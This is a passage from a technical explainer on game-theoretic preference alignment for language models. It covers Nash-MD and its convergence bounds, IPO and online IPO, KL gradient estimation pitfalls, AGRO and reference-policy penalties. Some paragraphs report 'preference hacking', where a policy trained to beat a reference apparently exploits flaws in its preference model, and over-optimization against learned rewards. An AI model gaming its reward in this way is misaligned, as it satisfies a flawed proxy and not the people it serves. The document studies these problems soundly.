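Now let π be the equilibrium π\* and combine the two. A policy beats itself half the time, so P(mₜ ≻ mₜ) = 1/2. The KL terms from the first lemma are exactly the ones needed to turn the ordinary preference into the regularized one:

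KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π\*, πₜ) + η[1/2 − Pτ(π\* ≻ mₜ)] + 2η²

The equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against any policy in the regularized game, so the bracket is never positive and can be dropped. Each step shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1 − ητ and adds at most 2η². With the decreasing step sizes above, induction gives

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1))

With a constant step size, the recursion stops improving at 2η/τ.

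The bound applies to the last policy and does not depend on the number of possible responses, which matters when there are 10^470 of them. But it requires many more steps when τ is small. It guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 8,900 steps at τ = 0.3, and after about 500,000 at τ = 0.04. Halving τ halves the worst-case advantage of a response over π\* but quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

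For about the first 16/τ steps, the bound is no tighter than the one that already holds for the reference policy μ. The equilibrium π\* scores at least 1/2 against μ in the regularized game, and its win probability is at most 1, so KL(π\*, μ) is at most 1/(2τ). By the same comparison, the constant-step floor of 2η/τ is informative only for η below 1/4.

### Playing the mixture or playing yourself

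Online mirror descent, the standard method for such games, has the same KL penalty toward mₜ as Nash-MD when applied to the regularized game, but the opponent is the current policy πₜ rather than mₜ. The proof above fails in this case because it requires the opponent and the starting point of the step to be the same policy. One can instead include the regularization toward μ in the payoff, but this adds a term τ log(πₜ/μ), which can be very large for responses that μ almost never produces.

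A calculation for rock-paper-scissors, which is not in Munos and colleagues' paper, shows how much the choice of opponent can matter. Let the winning move be preferred with certainty and let μ be uniform, so the equilibrium is one third each. Near the equilibrium, the preferences turn a small deviation by a quarter of a circle, and the reference policy shrinks it. In online mirror descent, each step multiplies the squared size of the deviation by

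(1−ητ)² + η²/12

In Nash-MD, the opponent's deviation is also smaller by a factor of 1−ητ, so the multiplier is

(1−ητ)² (1 + η²/12)

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference policy (τ = 0) | 1.021 | 1.083 | 1.101 |
| Online mirror descent, τ = 0.04 | 0.981 | 1.005 | 1.015 |
| Nash-MD, τ = 0.04 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 1.006 |

*Factor by which one step multiplies the squared deviation from equilibrium. The policy settles only if the factor is below 1.*

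At η = 1, only Nash-MD settles. This advantage covers a narrow range of step sizes, since online mirror descent settles for η below about 0.94 and Nash-MD for η below about 1.02. At η = 0.5, the two are nearly identical. The reference policy matters much more than the choice of opponent, since without it the deviation grows at every step size.

With a fixed reward, the strength of the previous-policy penalty, λ, affected only how fast the policy converged. In this game, it also determines whether the policy converges. For Nash-MD with τ = 0.04, a λ below about 0.94 makes the step too large, and the policy never settles.

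### Faster rates since then

Shani and colleagues, again including Munos, extended the game to conversations with several turns, in which people compare only the finished conversations. The game again has a horizon H and action values, but an action's value now depends on the opponent's policy as well as the player's own. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses the online mirror descent update with decreasing step sizes. They prove that its last policy has a divergence of at most 32HQ²/(τ²(t+1)) from the regularized equilibrium, where Q bounds the action values. This is the same 1/t rate as for Nash-MD, but Q depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any available action, which is at most 10^−470 when there are 10^470 possible responses. Shani and colleagues also analyse a variant that uses the geometric mixture.

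Later algorithms converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (Zhou et al., 2025) proves this for the last policy in the regularized game and proves a slower, polynomial rate for the original game. Extragradient methods take a trial step, evaluate the preferences there, and use the result for the real step. This counteracts the rotation.

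Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that a mirror descent algorithm can also converge exponentially in the regularized game. Its rate depends on how far the payoffs are from a simple difference of scores, so it converges quickly when preferences are nearly transitive. However, the step size must be set using this same quantity, which is hard to compute exactly for a large set of responses. They also study a simpler iteration, where each new policy is the best penalized reply to the last one. Its first step is RLHF with the average payoff against μ as the reward, and Nash-MD's first step has the same form. When preferences are nearly transitive, two steps capture most of the effect of the cycles.

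Other work seeks the equilibrium of the original game, without the bias from μ. Optimistic methods use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, which also damps the circling. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove that the duality gap, a measure of how much players could gain by deviating, falls like 1/T instead of the earlier 1/√T. They also prove that the last policy converges linearly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the last policy of a related optimistic method converges linearly after an initial phase, without regularization. So convergence doesn't require a reference policy, though the two reasons for staying near one still apply.

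Last-iterate convergence matters less when policies take little memory to store. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged, sample N responses to a prompt and run optimistic mirror descent on their probabilities. This makes the policies easy to average, and the guarantee applies to that average. Its duality gap is at most five times the product of the preference model's error and a measure of how badly the reference policy can miss good responses. They show that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

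Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, return to the two penalties. The first version of their paper used Mirror Prox, an extragradient-type method, to obtain linear convergence to the regularized equilibrium. The current version keeps the fixed reference and adds a second penalty, with weight λ, for leaving the previous solution. Each round solves the resulting game approximately. After k rounds, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at most

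(1 + τ/(2λ))^(−k) × (initial divergence) + 2ε/τ²

where ε measures how inaccurately each round is solved. With λ = τ, the first term falls by a third per round. A larger λ slows this down but makes each round's game easier. Perolat and colleagues had also solved a sequence of games, each centred on the last solution, but they dropped the original μ and so reached the unregularized equilibrium.

Unlike the guarantees for Nash-MD and MTPO, this analysis covers policies that depend on adjustable parameters, as neural networks do. For such policies, plain self-play by gradient steps has a guarantee only if τ is large enough, and the second penalty removes this condition. The proof still assumes that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters and that the gradient does not vanish at poor solutions. Under these assumptions, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε² for a softmax policy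 without prompts, where ε is now the target accuracy, and like 1/ε⁴ in the more general case with prompts. On an artificial game with a small neural network and 25 random seeds, a practical version with λ = 10τ came closer to equilibrium than Nash-MD, Zhou and colleagues' method and two other baselines. None of those four improved steadily.

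## Does the theory hold up in language models?

The convergence theorem for Nash-MD assumes a table with one probability for every possible response, exact preferences and an exact update at each step. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others. Munos and colleagues therefore replaced each part of the update with something they could compute, and called the result Nash-MD-PG (PG stands for policy gradient).

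### What Nash-MD-PG approximates

Nash-MD's opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy μ. Sampling from it exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Nash-MD-PG mixes the two models one token at a time. At each position, it takes a weighted average of their logits (the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities), with weight β on μ, and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

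The token-by-token mixture is a different distribution from the exact mixture, and Munos and colleagues left the difference for future work. Suppose both models choose between two first tokens, A and B, with equal probability. After A, they agree on what comes next. After B, the current policy gives two continuations 90% and 10%, while the reference gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 0.125, the token-by-token mixture still picks each first token half the time, but the exact mixture picks A 55% of the time. The exact mixture multiplies a response's weight by about 0.82 at each such disagreement, so ten of them would multiply it by 0.13. The token-by-token mixture removes this factor by renormalizing at every token.

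The exact mirror descent step becomes a single gradient step in the direction

∇log π(y|x) × [P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))]

where y comes from the current policy and y' from the token-by-token mixture. The previous-policy penalty has disappeared, because its gradient is zero at the previous policy and the algorithm takes only one step before moving on. The learning rate has to limit the movement instead, and it does so differently. In a table of logits, mirror descent changes each response's logit in proportion to its payoff. A policy gradient also multiplies the change by the response's current probability, so a good but rare response gains ground much more slowly.

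The mixture weight β also differs, falling from 1 toward 0 during training in the theorem but staying constant in Nash-MD-PG. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, at the fixed point with constant β, the mixture of the policy and μ is the equilibrium of a game with penalty weight τ/(1−β), and the policy is the best penalized reply to that mixture. For β = 0.125, this raises the penalty weight by only 14%. At β = 1, the policy is the best penalized reply to μ.

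Even without these approximations, the theorem would guarantee little at the settings Munos and colleagues used. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it bounds the divergence from equilibrium by 12.5. A policy could meet that bound and still make the equilibrium's typical responses about 270,000 times less likely than they are at equilibrium.

### The summarization experiment

In 2023, Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. They then used one or the other to train a smaller language model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, judged the summaries in place of human raters.

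| β | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to μ) | 14.8% |

*Each figure has a sampling margin of at most 2.3 percentage points.*

A little mixing seems to help, but a lot clearly hurts. The dip at 0.25 is larger than the sampling margin, so it probably reflects variation between training runs, which could also explain part of the lead at 0.125.

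The best-response policy was trained specifically to beat μ, but did so only 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the RLHF baseline. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits flaws in the preference model. Self-play showed a milder gap between training and evaluation. It scored 74.1% against RLHF under the training preference model with the KL penalties included, but PaLM 2 preferred it to RLHF only 48.9% of the time.

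Munos and colleagues write that they ran the experiment to show how to implement the method, and that it doesn't establish that one method is better. The two approaches used different learned models, a preference model with a peak accuracy of about 78% and a reward model with a peak accuracy of about 76%. All the Nash algorithms used the same hyperparameters.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

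Munos also co-wrote *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Like Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), IPO trains directly on recorded comparisons. Both are cases of a general objective, which is to maximize the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) minus τ KL(π, μ), where Ψ is an increasing function and y' comes from the policy that generated the data. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same optimum as DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q.

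DPO's Ψ goes to infinity as a preference approaches certainty, so no finite penalty can offset it. With two responses, if people prefer A with probability p, DPO shifts the log-odds of A from the reference by log(p/(1−p))/τ. IPO shifts them by (p − 1/2)/τ, which is at most 1/(2τ).

| People who prefer A | DPO's share for A | IPO's share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 57.4% | 73.1% | 56.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 79.1% |
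| 99% | almost 100% | 83.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 84.1% |

*With τ = 0.3 and a 50/50 reference policy.*

The same τ means a stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO, so near 50%, IPO moves about a quarter as far. The rows therefore matter more than the columns. The important difference is at the bottom of the table, where DPO reaches 100% for every value of τ.

Preferences can look near-certain because a dataset often contains only one judgment per pair, and a single judgment looks like a 100% preference. In RLHF, the separate reward model tends to moderate these extreme preferences, but DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

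IPO's loss for a pair with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ is

(log[π(y⁺)μ(y⁻)/(π(y⁻)μ(y⁺))] − 1/(2τ))²

If A wins a fraction p of its comparisons with B, the average target for A's log-odds relative to μ is p/(2τ) − (1−p)/(2τ) = (p − 1/2)/τ. Even if A wins every comparison, the target is finite, at 1/(2τ), and the loss penalizes exceeding it.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this still doesn't keep π close to μ. Both losses constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses, A and B. If the data never include a third response, C, the policy can move nearly all its probability to C while the ratio of A to B stays on target. The KL divergence in the objective would prevent this, but the loss on a limited dataset does not.

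### Online IPO and IPO-MD

IPO's objective compares the policy's responses with those of whatever policy generated the data, as the formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. In the online IPO of Calandriello and colleagues, the current policy instead generates both responses, and a trained preference model labels them. The training gradient treats the sampling distribution as fixed.

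The online IPO loss then has zero gradient only at the regularized Nash equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also proved that its average gradient points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in the regularized game. The survey describes online IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD, but the gradients match only for Nash-MD-PG with β = 0. Online DPO generally has a different stationary point. With two responses, that point matches the equilibrium of this game only when people are evenly split between them.

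IPO-MD samples both responses from the mixture instead. For the same τ and β, it has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG. Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarization again. They used 770-million-parameter policies and three random seeds, and tuned each method separately.

| Method | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 62.1% |
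| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 52.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | – |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds. Mixing in the reference policy therefore had no measurable benefit here, although Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2% of the time in the earlier experiment. Munos and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers.

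Equilibrium theory doesn't explain why IPO-MD beats Nash-MD-PG either, since both methods have the same target when they use the same settings. Their tuned settings may have differed. IPO-MD also updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient less noisy, while Nash-MD-PG updates the probability of only one.

The wins over RLHF likely overstate the other methods' advantage. Calandriello and colleagues chose the RLHF checkpoint after 10,000 steps by comparing it with the starting model. They trained the other methods for up to 30,000 steps and picked the settings and checkpoints that performed best against this RLHF model.

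### Differentiating an estimate of KL

Computing the KL penalty exactly would also require a sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from samples. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a good estimate of the divergence can give a bad gradient. KL(π, μ) is an average under π, so changing π changes both the quantity being averaged and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate misses the change in how often responses occur.

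| Estimate from one response y | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| log(π(y)/μ(y)) | KL(π, μ) | zero |
| log(π(y)/μ(y)) + μ(y)/π(y) − 1 | KL(π, μ) | gradient of KL(μ, π) |
| ½ [log(π(y)/μ(y))]² | roughly KL(π, μ) when the policies are close | gradient of KL(π, μ) |

Differentiating the first estimate gives ∇log π(y), which averages to zero under π because probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty only adds noise. The second estimate adds a correction, μ/π − 1, that averages to zero and usually makes the estimate more precise. The correction's gradient does not average to zero, however. It averages to the gradient of the divergence in the reverse order, KL(μ‖π). Multiplying the correction by a constant c leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the regularization by c, so the strength of the regularization depends on a choice the programmer made to reduce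 noise. The third estimate is biased, but its gradient, log(π(y)/μ(y)) ∇log π(y), averages to the gradient of the intended divergence, KL(π‖μ).

In the two-response example with τ = 0.3, A's share is 73.1% under the intended penalty and 70.7% under the reversed one. With τ = 0.05, the shares are 99.8% and 92.4%. The two penalties give similar results when the policy stays close to the reference, but the results differ more as it moves away.

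Tang and Munos found the same pattern in experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with a penalty weight of 0.001. The second and third estimates gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. The first, which in effect trains without a penalty, led to the most divergence at a given reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them, so that the two policies started far apart. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, while the reversed one made little progress.

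Many programs also mishandle sequences by adding up a separate KL gradient for each token, which ignores that an early token affects the divergence at later ones. The correct gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the sequence. This version reduced the divergence faster in the imitation experiment.

Tang and Munos warn that these errors may affect widely used open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct. They also found one of them in the published pseudocode for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The mathematics experiment suggests that the reversed penalty does little harm while the policy stays near μ. Tang and Munos expect it could matter more in long training runs, but they didn't test one.

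### Learning from another policy's responses

A correct KL gradient can still give the wrong result if the responses come from another policy, such as an older version of the model. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which Munos co-wrote, shows this in a tabular experiment.

The two-response example with τ = 0.3 shows why. If all the data come from the 50/50 reference, the reward pushes the log-odds of A upward with a constant gradient of 0.075. The KL gradient is an average under the current policy and fades as B becomes rare, so it never exceeds 0.067. The policy therefore ends up always choosing A, when it should choose A 73.1% of the time.

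At the RLHF optimum, r(x,y) − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) is the same for every response to a prompt. Tang and colleagues' method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), uses this consistency condition by minimizing the variance of the quantity over whatever responses are available. In the example, if a fraction q of the data is A, the variance is q(1−q)(0.3 − 0.3 × log-odds)². This is zero at log-odds of 1, a probability of 73.1%, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. With two responses per prompt, the update resembles IPO's but uses the reward difference in place of the preference. Tang and colleagues report that AGRO outperformed their baselines on mathematical reasoning.

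*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, again including Munos, 2025) applies the same optimum to individual tokens. It defines a token's advantage, the change in expected success after choosing it, as τ log(π/μ). Adding these advantages to an initial estimate for the prompt gives an action value at every position. These values satisfy the KL-regularized Bellman equation between tokens for any π, so training only has to make the final value match the reward and needs no separate value network.

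Cohen and colleagues' method solved more programming contest problems within ten attempts than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm. It also ran about 85% faster, because off-policy training copies the latest model less often to the machines that generate responses. Cohen and colleagues interpret the ten-attempt result as a sign of more diverse solutions, which the theory predicts. If every correct program gets the same reward, the regularized optimum gives those programs the same relative probabilities as μ does.

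### Does training need a reference policy?

A KL penalty is surprisingly small for rare responses. If π puts all its probability on a response that μ produces one time in a million, the KL divergence is log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8. At τ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, so a reward model that overrates the response by 0.7 would outweigh it. The chi-squared divergence, defined as the average of π/μ under π minus 1, would be about a million in the same case. This steeper penalty fits the problem better because a dataset sampled from μ contains almost no evidence about such a response.

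Huang, Zhan and colleagues argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that KL regularization can be too weak to prevent over-optimization. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their chi-squared method as provably robust to over-optimization, unlike standard DPO. Preferences lie between 0 and 1, but this bound gives Nash-MD-PG very little protection when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the difference between always winning and always losing can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of 10⁵⁴. In the summarization experiment, the best-response policy appeared to exploit the preference model despite its KL penalty.

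One reply is to collect better data instead of changing the penalty. Calandriello and colleagues note that training on responses close to the policy's own can replace some regularization. This works best if people judge the new responses, but their experiments used a fixed preference model, which can make the same mistake every time.

Some training of reasoning models drops the reference penalty. If a program can check the answer, the reward stays accurate far from μ to the extent that the checker is reliable, which weakens one of Munos and colleagues' two reasons for the penalty. The penalty can also limit success on hard problems. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the regularized optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.1, a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts reaches a success rate of 96%, but one that it solves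 once in a million attempts reaches only 2%. At the weight of 0.001 that Tang and Munos used, this limit is irrelevant in practice.

Even a tiny penalty affects which correct answers remain in the long run. *Rate or Fate?* analyses GRPO without a KL term and finds that the type of correct solution that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others. It also finds that a checker's errors only slow learning as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, but wrong answers take over completely if it accepts them more often. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same reversal. A reference penalty would limit the damage from a checker that favours wrong answers.

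*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) removes μ but keeps a KL penalty, which measures divergence from the policy that generated each response, usually a slightly older copy of the model. With this previous-policy penalty, the target of each update is a mirror descent step. The loss is AGRO's variance with the older copy in place of μ. As in the two-response example with τ = 0, repeated updates can move the policy arbitrarily far from where it started.

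Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that their token-level method matches a version of PPO with two penalties, one for moving away from the previous policy (weighted by λ) and one for moving away from the reference policy (weighted by τ). For a given τ, one setting determines λ, and in their experiments they chose the value that makes λ zero, which leaves only the reference penalty. With 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue, the method optimized the regularized reward about as well as PPO, and language model judges preferred its responses. The setting has a Bellman recursion, as in *Leverage the Average* (2020), but no discounting. This makes the factor 1/(1−γ) in the 2020 bounds infinite, so the bounds cannot be used to judge whether a previous-policy penalty would have helped.
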